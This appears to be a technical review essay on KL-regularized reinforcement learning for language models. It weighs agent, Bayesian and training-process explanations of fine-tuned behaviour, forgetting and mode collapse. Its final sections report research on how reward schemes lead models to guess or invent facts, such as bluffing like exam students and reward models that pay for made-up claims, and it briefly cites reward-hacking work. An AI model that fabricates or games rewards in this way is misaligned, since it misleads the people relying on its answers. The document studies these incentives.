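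### The case for a posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, object to treating a language model as a policy at all. If training only maximizes reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the responses tied for the highest score. They call this distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the one that maximizes reward. They cite declines in fluency and variety that researchers had seen in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. A collapsed model's probabilities also no longer indicate how sure it is.

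On their account, the KL penalty turns reward maximization into a different problem. The first step is to solve the tilt for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Substituting this into the objective makes the reference terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

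Since $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy being trained, maximizing penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence to $\pi^*$. In the example, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.247 and the reference model is 0.294 nats away from $\pi^*$, so its penalized reward should be 0.247 − 0.5 × 0.294, or 0.1. This matches its expected reward, because the reference model incurs no penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

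To make $\pi^*$ a posterior, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether a response is optimal. They shift the rewards so that none is above zero, then set the probability that a response is optimal to $e^{r/\beta}$. In the example, this probability is 1 for the better response and 0.135 for the worse one. Bayes' rule then gives the better response a posterior probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135) = 0.451, the same as the tilt. The calculation matches Ortega's acceptance test because accepting a draw and learning that it is optimal are the same event, so one procedure is both the agent's search and the Bayesian's update.

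This view has the practical advantage of separating two ways fine-tuning can go wrong. Developers may define a bad target distribution, or define a good one and fail to reach it. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, applies the posterior reading to both RLHF and RLVR but does not claim that practical algorithms reach the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal result still holds when the only restraint is early stopping or PPO's restriction on each step, though it describes such limiting results as only suggestive of practice in any case.

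Korbak and colleagues also note that maximizing reward without a penalty produces degenerate text, while Generative Distributional Control, which fits a target distribution without maximizing reward, does about as well as penalized reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds by matching a distribution rather than by maximizing reward.

This argument is good against an agent with free information. It is much weaker against one that pays, since that agent also faces the penalty and also keeps some variety. At realistic settings, the posterior itself nearly collapses. With β at 0.05 and a gap of 1, the worse response in the example keeps a probability of about 2 in 100 million. When a program marks answers right or wrong, all the right ones get the same reward, so reward maximization permits any mixture of them. That may be part of why the *Olmo 3* developers could drop the penalty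 from RLVR without trouble.

Korbak and colleagues mention that expected reward rises during RLHF training roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a pattern their account does not explain. Part of this follows from the tilt. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimum for each β gains $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ in expected reward. With σ = 1, the gain is 2 at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats. But this formula compares finished optima at different values of β, whereas the observed curve follows one model through training, and neither reading specifies the path that model should take.

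### What could separate them

Behavior at the optimum cannot distinguish the two readings, because both specify the same $\pi^*$ and therefore agree on every probability and every statistic computed from it. Conversely, *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats Bayes' rule itself as a bounded-optimal choice. If utility is the log-likelihood and the price is 1, the agent's best policy is the ordinary posterior.

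| Term | Agent reading | Bayesian reading |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | default | prior |
| $r/\beta$ | utility in units of the information price | log-likelihood, up to a constant |
| β | price per nat | discount on the evidence |
| $\pi^*$ | best tradeoff | posterior |
| $\beta\log Z$ | net payoff | β times the log-probability of the evidence, up to a constant |

The probabilities alone are also not enough to recover β. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) shows that they determine rewards only up to a constant for each context. They don't determine the scale of the rewards either, since a shift of 2 in the log-odds is consistent with a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5, or with a gap of 2 and a β of 1.

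The two readings give β different meanings. For the agent, β is either the penalty per unit of information or the multiplier on an information budget, and *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) treats these as two views of one optimization. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no such parameter, since it gives evidence a weight of exactly 1. In their Bayesian reading, Korbak and colleagues fold β into the reward.

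The two readings differ clearly for RLHF rewards, where reward gaps are labelers' log-odds. At a β of 1, optimal tuning would multiply the reference odds by the labelers' odds, which looks like a sensible update. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it multiplies them by the labelers' odds raised to the 50th power. If labelers prefer a response 60% of the time, their odds are 1.5, and the tuned model's odds rise by a factor of more than 600 million. To justify this increase, a Bayesian would need something like fifty independent pieces of evidence, each that strong and all favoring the same response, whereas an agent would need only a low price of information. The agent reading seems more natural for this recipe, which may be why Fan calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood.

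RLVR seems to fit the Bayesian reading better. With the *Tulu 3* settings, a reward of 10 for a correct answer and a β of 0.05, the tilt favors correct answers by a factor of $e^{200}$. The optimum is then practically the reference model's distribution over responses, conditioned on the checker accepting them. That acceptance is the evidence, and a program can test for it. In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega reserves the literal Bayesian reading for roughly this situation, where a single probability model contains both the behavior and the signal. He notes that payoffs then have to match log-likelihood ratios, so they cannot be set independently of the evidence.

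That restriction matters when rewards change. Suppose developers in the running example double the reward gap from 1 to 2 because the topic has become more important. An agent with a constant price raises the probability of the better response from 0.451 to 0.858. An agent with a fixed budget stays at 0.451. A Bayesian who takes the labelers' judgments as the evidence also stays at 0.451, because the labelers are no surer than before. The Bayesian would move to 0.858 if a second, independent group of labelers agreed with the first.

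The optimizer receives only the size of the gap, so if engineers double it and keep β fixed, the optimum is 0.858 whatever their reason. The readings therefore disagree about whether β should stay fixed. A useful experiment has to raise the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. Even then, a model whose choices don't change could be a Bayesian or an agent with a fixed information budget.

### The penalty ends with training

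The agent reading also has problems. A deployed model incurs no penalty for departing from the reference model, so it is hard to see why it would act as if using information were penalized.

One reply is that the decision happens during training. In *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, Ortega treats learning as a bounded-rational choice, where the training sample is the observation and the learned predictor is the action. The agent would then be the whole training run, and the deployed model would be the action it chose. People do something similar when they work out a rule once and then follow it without thinking.

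This reply explains where the tuned probabilities came from, but it gives little reason to expect a finished model to change its behavior when a prompt mentions higher stakes, because fine-tuning set the tradeoff using the old rewards. A model might still respond to stakes because it was trained on a lot of text about how people respond to them, but β would not explain that response.

The objection is weaker when the search continues after training. A system that draws responses and rejects most of them uses computing time on every draw, and could sensibly draw more when more is at stake. Nobody can adjust the weights of a black-box agent, so any extra computation has to happen at run time. In these systems the cost of information is real, but it applies to the whole system rather than to the language model inside it.

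### The prompt is free to read

In rational inattention, the agent incurs a penalty for learning the state of the world. A language model and its reference both receive the full prompt. A policy that copies the reference incurs no penalty, however closely its answers depend on details of the prompt.

Ortega's formulation already lets the agent see an observation without penalty. The agent is penalized when it lets the observation change its action. But he measures that change from the agent's average behavior across all observations, whereas the reference policy is different for every prompt.

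Work on simulated robots has a better answer. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, trained agents together with a default policy that could see only part of the situation. A simulated humanoid has to walk wherever its goal is, so a default that cannot see the goal can still learn to walk. Let $D$ be what the default can see and $G$ what is hidden from it. They show that the penalty is at least as large as the information about $G$ that reaches the action $a$:

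$$I(G;a\mid D)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid G,D)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid D)\big)\Big]$$

Engineers call this an information bottleneck. The agent can use everything in $D$ for free and pays only for what the default lacks.

In fine-tuning, $D$ is the prompt. The reference lacks the reward function, so the agent pays for information about what its developers want. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) analyzes almost this case, with many tasks that differ only in their rewards and one default policy that does not know the task. The best default is a mixture of the policies for the separate tasks. It acts sensibly when the task is unknown, as a developer might want a general-purpose starting model to do.

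Suppose half of all developers want concise answers and half want detailed ones. The best default is a reference model that gives each style half the time. Tuning it completely to one developer's taste results in a KL divergence of one bit from the reference, which is exactly the information needed to say which kind of developer it is. If the reference gives detailed answers 90% of the time, the average divergence rises to 1.74 bits. The extra 0.74 bits comes from the badly chosen default and provides no more information about the developer.

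I think this is the best version of the agent reading, but it no longer gives a reason to expect a tuned model to skim long prompts or miss details in them, as a person with limited attention might. It also depends on a population of possible reward functions, while a fine-tuning run has only one, and developers do not choose the reference by averaging over the others.

Ortega encounters a related difficulty in his draft on language models. Tilting whole strings would also change which prompts the model expects, although users write the prompts without regard to the reward function. He proposes replacing the KL penalty with mutual information, which would bring the method closer to rational inattention. The draft ends there and leaves the contents of the mutual information term blank.

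### New prompts

The objective is an average over training prompts, so two models that both match $\pi^*$ on all of them get the same score. The two can still behave quite differently on new prompts, and nearly all prompts in deployment are new.

A defender of the agent reading can extend it to new prompts. A reward model can score a response to any prompt, so the tilt is also defined on new ones, and a researcher can check the test equation there. A slope of 1 on held-out prompts would be stronger evidence than a slope of 1 on training prompts, which might show only that the optimization succeeded. But the extension requires an extra assumption about how neural networks generalize, which does not follow from the price of information.

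Hedging does not always protect a learner when deployment differs from training. Ortega gives a condition under which the learner's built-in caution covers the mismatch, but losses can be arbitrarily bad when it does not. The size of the mismatch alone does not determine which will happen. In one of his examples, a learner faces two situations and usually takes a different action in each. If it does so 90% of the time, changing every loss by 0.1 can raise or lower its average loss by 0.08, depending only on the direction of the changes.

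The Bayesian reading has the same problem. Korbak and colleagues point out that the posterior may be a distribution the model can't produce with any setting of its parameters. The posterior for one prompt also doesn't constrain the posterior for the next. To predict what a tuned model does on new prompts, both readings need a separate account of how gradient updates change a network.

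## The view that the training process explains the resemblance

The agent and Bayesian readings both describe the policy that would maximize the penalized objective. A third view is that the resemblance comes from the training process. A tuned model starts as the reference and changes in a limited number of small steps, so it might resemble the reference even without a penalty. Researchers can test this by setting β to zero, which removes the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then depends only on expected reward. If models trained this way still stay close to the reference, the penalty cannot be the reason.

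### The same tilt with no penalty

The cleanest version of the argument uses mirror ascent, an idealized training algorithm. At each step it moves from the current policy $\pi_k$ to the solution of a small problem:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

where η is the step size. This is the penalized objective again, with the current policy in place of the reference and 1/η in place of β, so its solution is also a tilt:

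$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\propto\pi_k(y)\,e^{\eta\,r(y)}$$

*Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) gives this update with the advantage, which is the reward minus the policy's average reward, in place of the reward. The average is the same for every response, so it disappears in the rescaling. Starting from the reference and taking $T$ steps adds up the exponents:

$$\pi_T(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta T\,r(y)}$$

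This is the exponential tilt with ηT in place of 1/β, although the procedure has no penalty for distance from the reference. Engineers would get the same result if they updated the reference, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, but did so after every step.

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) notes that mirror ascent is the same as the natural policy gradient in the tabular case, where the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response to each prompt. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters.

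A penalty toward a fixed reference alters the update. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives the penalized step, which is easiest to read in log-odds. Let $d_k$ be how far the log-odds between two responses have moved from the reference after $k$ steps, and $\Delta r$ their reward gap. Then

$$d_{k+1}=(1-\beta\eta)\,d_k+\eta\,\Delta r$$

Each step adds ηΔr to the log-odds, and the penalty removes a fraction βη of their movement so far. The two effects balance when the log-odds have moved by Δr/β, in agreement with the test equation. Without the penalty, the log-odds keep growing.

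The table uses the earlier example, in which the reference gives the better response a probability of 0.1 and the reward gap is 1. The step size is 0.1.

| Steps | Probability of the better response, β = 0.5 | Probability of the better response, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 19.9% | 23.2% |
| 20 | 28.6% | 45.1% |
| 50 | 41.3% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 44.8% | 99.96% |

After 20 steps, the unpenalized policy exactly matches the final policy of an agent with a β of 0.5. An economist who saw only that checkpoint would infer an information cost of 0.5 units of reward per nat, though nobody had set one. By step 100, the inferred cost would have fallen to 0.1. Early stopping therefore acts like an information cost, which fits a remark by Leo Gao and colleagues that the penalty in RLHF has much the same effect as early stopping.

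The penalty also takes roughly 1/(βη) steps to have an effect. At *Tulu 3*'s β of 0.05 and the step size used here, that would be 200 steps. In a much shorter run, the size and number of the steps determine the tilt, and β hardly matters.

At every step, mirror ascent reproduces the first two predictions of the agent reading. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and prior log-odds carry over with a slope of 1. Only the prediction about reward size differs, because ηT replaces 1/β.

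### What ordinary gradients do instead

Most training code follows the ordinary gradient. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this does to a tabular policy in the limit of very small steps. If $p_i$ is the current probability of response $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

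Under mirror ascent, the right-hand side would be just the reward gap, $a_i-a_j$. The extra factors here come from sampling. The trainer draws common responses more often, so they get more of the updates. The paper's abstract describes the log-ratio as changing linearly in the reward difference, which is true of mirror ascent but not of this equation.

As a result, the log-odds no longer shift by the same amount on every prompt. Take two prompts, each with a reward gap of 1 between its two responses. The better response starts at a probability of 0.1 on the first prompt and 0.001 on the second. When training has raised the log-odds by 2 on the first prompt, it has raised them by only about 0.012 on the second. If we plot tuned log-odds against reference log-odds, the slope between these two points is about 1.4. A slope above 1 means that training has exaggerated the model's earlier leanings.

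The ordinary gradient also changes the relative probabilities of equally good responses. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, which the reference gives with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.6. The correct answers have a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. The tilt keeps the two correct answers at 3 to 1 for any β. Under the ordinary gradient, the ratio is about 8 to 1 when the policy reaches 90% accuracy and 24 to 1 at 99%, and it keeps rising. The policy stays the same only when every response has the same reward, because then all the advantages are zero.

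Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximizing expected reward inevitably makes a policy collapse onto one outcome, and that a KL penalty can only soften the collapse. The first claim is true of their idealized policy, but the second is too strong. The penalty changes the objective, and the new objective has a single optimum where the ratio is still 3 to 1, though a real training run may not reach it.

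Experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest that it may not. In a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, a policy trained with GRPO ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to propose hypotheses that fit some evidence, with the same reward for every valid one. On a task about causal graphs, samples from the model trained with GRPO and a KL penalty covered 16% of the valid graphs. Dividing each reward by how often the outcome appeared in the group raised coverage to 44%. They do not report the untuned model's coverage, so it is unclear how much variety GRPO had removed.

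### Do unpenalized models stay close?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the most direct evidence for the process view in *RL's Razor*. They compared reinforcement learning with imitation (supervised fine-tuning), using no KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to do math, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then measured forgetting, meaning lost performance on unrelated tasks. Among models that were equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. On math, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on unrelated tasks.

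Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in two ways that could explain this. It is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses it has just produced, and it also pushes down the probability of bad responses. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Learns from wrong answers | Ignores wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | GRPO | reinforcement of correct answers only |
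| Answers from outside | SimPO, a relative of DPO | supervised fine-tuning |

Both on-policy methods reached a given accuracy with less KL divergence from the starting model, and both forgot less. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

To test whether distance itself causes forgetting, the researchers used a toy problem small enough to train to completion. A small network learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They measured forgetting by how well the network still recognized pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. They also computed the always-correct labels closest to the starting network. When they trained the network to imitate those labels, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

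The R² of 0.96 is for the toy network. For the language models it was 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimates. Their best predictor was KL divergence with the starting model as the first argument, whereas the fine-tuning penalty puts it second. The penalty's order did nearly as well on the toy problem, with an R² of 0.93.

One proposed explanation for why on-policy training stays close to the starting model is based on a theorem. If we discard a model's wrong responses and keep the right ones in proportion, the result is the always-correct policy nearest to the model in KL divergence. In this account, policy gradient training is a repeated cycle of sampling responses, discarding the wrong ones, and refitting the model to the rest. Under suitable conditions, it converges to the correct policy nearest the starting model, which is also the limit of the exponential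 tilt as β goes to zero.

That seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, whose policy ends up on a single answer. The results differ because the theorem requires each refit to be exact, or the refitting errors to have a finite sum. Small gradient steps fail this condition in the example with two correct answers. The error at step t is roughly the probability still on the wrong answer, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so the errors have an infinite sum. The theorem therefore describes a trainer that refits almost completely each time. Shenfeld and colleagues add that neural networks do not in general satisfy the theorem's other assumptions.

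### A weaker link between distance and forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that on-policy data is what matters but doubt that KL divergence explains why. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. On the puzzle, supervised fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised its puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks.

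They also ran GRPO with a β of 0.05 and with a β of zero, which removes the penalty. The two versions gained and forgot about equally, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. This comparison is close to a direct test of the penalty, which usually had little effect at 0.05.

Across models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. This is not directly comparable with 0.96, which is an R². Squaring 0.52 gives 0.27, and it is fairer to compare that with the 0.71 for language models. Some of the gap probably comes from pooling tasks with very different scales. One GRPO run on the puzzle had a KL divergence of 70.6 nats and no forgetting, while a supervised run on general knowledge had a divergence of 3.0 nats and a loss of 14 points.

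The result hardest to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' account involves models trained on their own correct answers. Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. By the theorem's logic, those responses come from the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, so training on them should change the model least. Yet the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge this way. Drawing new responses at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting. The target alone therefore does not determine where a model ends up. With a small, fixed sample and a high learning rate, a model can apparently overshoot a nearby target.

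Two smaller comparisons also suggest that distance is not the whole explanation. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had drifted almost equally by another measure (0.01093 and 0.01092), but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning retained more than the supervised one despite a larger KL divergence.

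On-policy sampling isn't sufficient either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) examines self-distillation, in which a model writes its own responses but is trained to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that sees extra context. The model then moves further than it needs to for the same success rate. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget once the new task was far enough from anything they already did.

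### How far reasoning models drift

Much RLVR already runs without a penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, with the penalty set to zero, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several other projects that got better results without one.

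In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and its tuned versions at every position in the tuned versions' responses to competition math problems. The probabilities nearly matched at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and over 98% for SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe than DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions.

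This supports the process view, though less than the percentages suggest. At most of the matching positions, the base model was already nearly certain of the next token, so there was little to change. The remaining 17% still amounts to 1,700 tokens in a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. Replacing a small share of the tuned model's tokens with the base model's choices brought accuracy back down to the base level, so a model can agree with its reference on nearly every token and still give answers the reference rarely would.

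Training does not keep a model close to its reference indefinitely, either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on failed runs, describes runs that look successful because reward rises steadily, but KL divergence from the reference climbs without bound and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The unpenalized tilt should behave this way if nobody stops it. *APO* (2025) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that GRPO without a penalty learned to reason faster, but the penalized version did better on general benchmarks.

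A large penalty can keep a policy close to its starting model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six values of β on a small Qwen model. At the largest, 0.3, variety on a meal-planning task was 0.93 on the paper's scale, about the same as the starting model's 0.91. On a math task, the model trained with the same β solved only 21% of problems in eight tries, while a method that replayed earlier solutions reached 82%. If a correct answer earns 1, a β of 0.3 allows the odds of being correct to rise by a factor of at most 28, so the tilt predicts a low score on hard problems. The process view is better supported at the much smaller values most developers use.

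### Whether an as-if cost is enough

A defender of the agent reading can accept nearly all of this. Economists usually have to infer the price of information from choices, and they do not much care whether it comes from mental fatigue or a short deadline. If a tuned model's probabilities match a tilt, the model acts as if information had a price, and 1/(ηT) can serve as that price as well as β can. Each step of mirror ascent even solves the agent's problem, with 1/η as the price of moving away from the current policy.

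The reply works as long as one price fits all the choices. At any given checkpoint, one price does fit under mirror ascent, but not under the ordinary gradient. In the two-prompt example, the implied price is 0.5 for the prompt where the better response started at a probability of 0.1, and about 80 for the prompt where it started at 0.001. An economist who estimated the price from the first prompt would badly mispredict the model's choices on the second, so the agent reading would lose its main advantage.

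Varying β and the length of training separately would help distinguish the two views. If the penalty determines the shift in log-odds, the shift should level off at the reward gap divided by β. If the training process determines it, the shift should grow with the number of steps and hardly depend on β. The runs would have to be long, because the two views predict similar shifts early in training.

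One result already suggests that the training path matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared periodically renewing the reference with keeping it fixed and lowering β on a matching schedule. Both procedures have the same optimum if each round converges, but renewing the reference gave better results. So at least one procedure did not reach its optimum, or the optimum does not determine everything that matters.

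Comparing pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt would be a sharper test. The tilt preserves the reference model's odds between the two answers, whether a penalty or mirror ascent produced it, while the ordinary gradient favors the answer that was more common. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) find the same contrast in a model that first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. Without a penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. If training runs to convergence with any positive penalty, the policy keeps the base model's proportions among the strategies that survive.

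Cheng and colleagues made measurements that come close to this test. They took 16 responses to each of 240 questions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, before and after reinforcement learning on math. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the tuned model used the same one in all 16 responses. But a tilt would also drop strategies that often fail, so the lower count fits either account. Deciding between them would require comparing only strategies that succeed equally often and checking whether their odds had changed.

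## Do tuned models fall back on a default when they are uncertain?

Under the penalized objective, the tuned policy should match its default, the reference policy, when every response to a prompt earns the same reward. Whether tuned models fall back on this default when they are uncertain depends on what "uncertain" means. The reward model may be unable to tell responses apart, the reward may be noisy, or the language model may not know the answer.

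### What the formula predicts

If the reward model scores responses exactly equally, tuning leaves the reference policy unchanged, but even a small difference in scores can shift it noticeably. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of 0.002 changes the odds between two responses by about 10%, even though a gap that small means labelers prefer one response only 50.05% of the time. Learned reward models probably almost never produce scores that close, so a full return to the reference policy should be rare in RLHF.

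Ties are common in RLVR, where a program gives every wrong answer a zero. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO draws 16 responses. In 85% of groups, all 16 are wrong, so every reward equals the group average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. On questions far beyond the model's ability, training mostly preserves the reference model's behavior, except for changes caused by training on other questions.

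Because only expected reward enters the exponent, noise that averages to zero should leave the optimum unchanged. A cautious person might prefer a response with a steadier reward, but the formula has no aversion to risk. (Careless human raters are a different problem, because their mistakes shrink the average gap.)

The formula doesn't account for what the language model doesn't know. If the question is someone's birthday, the correct date earns a reward of 1 and the other 364 earn 0, whether or not the model has ever seen the date. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the correct date by exp(1/β), even if no setting of the model's parameters could pick out that date.

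We can represent ignorance by supposing that the model cannot tell certain questions apart. It must then give the same response probabilities to all of them, so the best policy depends on the average reward of each response over the group. If the reference can't tell the questions apart either, the best policy is again a tilt, with these averages in the exponent, and ignorance affects the policy only through them. For a large group of unknown birthdays, every date has an average reward of about 1/365.

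### A blind guess

Experiments on a small model suggest that fine-tuning does treat unknown questions as a group. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, started from the idea that a model can fit familiar training examples by using what it learned in pretraining. For unfamiliar ones it has little to use, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with such questions. The best it can do without looking at the question is

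$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward function for example $i$. They call this distribution an intelligent "blind guess", and predicted that a tuned model would drift toward it as test questions became less familiar.

They used Llama 2 7B and measured how familiar each question was before fine-tuning, by showing the pretrained model a few worked examples followed by the question. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the unfamiliarity score was the negative log-probability of the correct letter. A training question counted as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, meaning the model gave the correct letter a probability below 70%. For TriviaQA, where answers are short free text, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted it as unfamiliar if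 more than six were wrong.

The first experiments used supervised fine-tuning on MMLU questions, half of them familiar and half unfamiliar. In one version, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D for all questions. In the other, the unfamiliar questions had only B or C as targets, half each. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model's predictions moved toward 25% for each letter, and the second's toward 50% B and 50% C.

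On TriviaQA, a model trained only on correct answers gave wrong answers more often as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, abstained more often instead. A third was trained with just as many "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned to questions at random, and its behavior did not vary with familiarity. The second model's behavior therefore depended on which questions had "I don't know" as the target, not just on how many did.

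Kang and colleagues then trained two versions of the model using reinforcement learning with PPO. Both received 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four letters earns 2 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed at random more often, while the other abstained more often.

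### Whose default is it?

Both versions started from the same model, which Kang and colleagues had trained to abstain on half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA ones. The versions moved in opposite directions, each toward the uninformed response with the higher average reward. If uncertainty sent a tuned model back to its reference policy, both should have moved toward the starting model's abstention rates. The result looks more like the default in rational inattention, which an agent chooses based on payoffs and applies to all the questions it doesn't distinguish.

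The experiment doesn't rule out a fixed default, however. The MMLU runs had no KL penalty. The TriviaQA runs had a β of 0.1, so a reward gap of 3 would have multiplied the odds by $e^{30}$, enough to outweigh the preferences of any realistic reference model. With average rewards in the exponent, the fixed-default formula predicts much the same drift, and only a far larger penalty would have distinguished the two accounts.

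Rational inattention also fits these results imperfectly. In the standard theory, an agent's default is its average behavior across all situations. For the model with B-or-C targets, the training average was 12.5% each for A and D and 37.5% each for B and C. The model approached 50% each for B and C, so its default came from the unfamiliar questions alone. The theory can explain this if the model detects unfamiliar questions without using any attention and has a separate default for them. The selective abstention on TriviaQA suggests that it did detect them.

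Supervised fine-tuning also differs from the economic model in how it teaches a model to guess. If 70% of the unfamiliar targets had been B and 30% C, the model would have learned to answer in those proportions, while a rationally inattentive agent that had learned nothing about the question would always pick B. Reinforcement learning is closer to the economic model because it teaches the blind guess that maximizes average reward. But neither kind of training let Llama 2 pay for the missing facts, so its default arose without a price of information.

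### When the reward model doesn't know either

Reward models also fall back on a default when an input is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the model's predictions for other unfamiliar inputs moved toward a high reward, and when they were all incorrect, the predictions moved toward a low one. A reward model may therefore give a claim it can't evaluate a much higher score than a vaguer alternative, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model and making things up.

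The test used short biographies and plot summaries, adding 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. One reward model was trained on text written by GPT-3.5. Its training data included high scores for claims it had no means of checking, and it greatly overrated unfamiliar claims. The other was trained on Llama 2's own text, which is often wrong on unfamiliar subjects, and it did not overrate unfamiliar claims.

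| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2's text | 64% | 80% |

The PPO model trained with the more pessimistic reward model fell back on saying less about unfamiliar subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, it wrote one sentence about a series of short films featuring puppets. The supervised model invented a yellow, furry dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy.

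### Why guessing pays

Most grading schemes make guessing a better default than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who bluff on exams. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

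A penalty for errors changes this. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the grader can deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. In the Llama 2 experiments where abstaining earned 0, the threshold was 60%.

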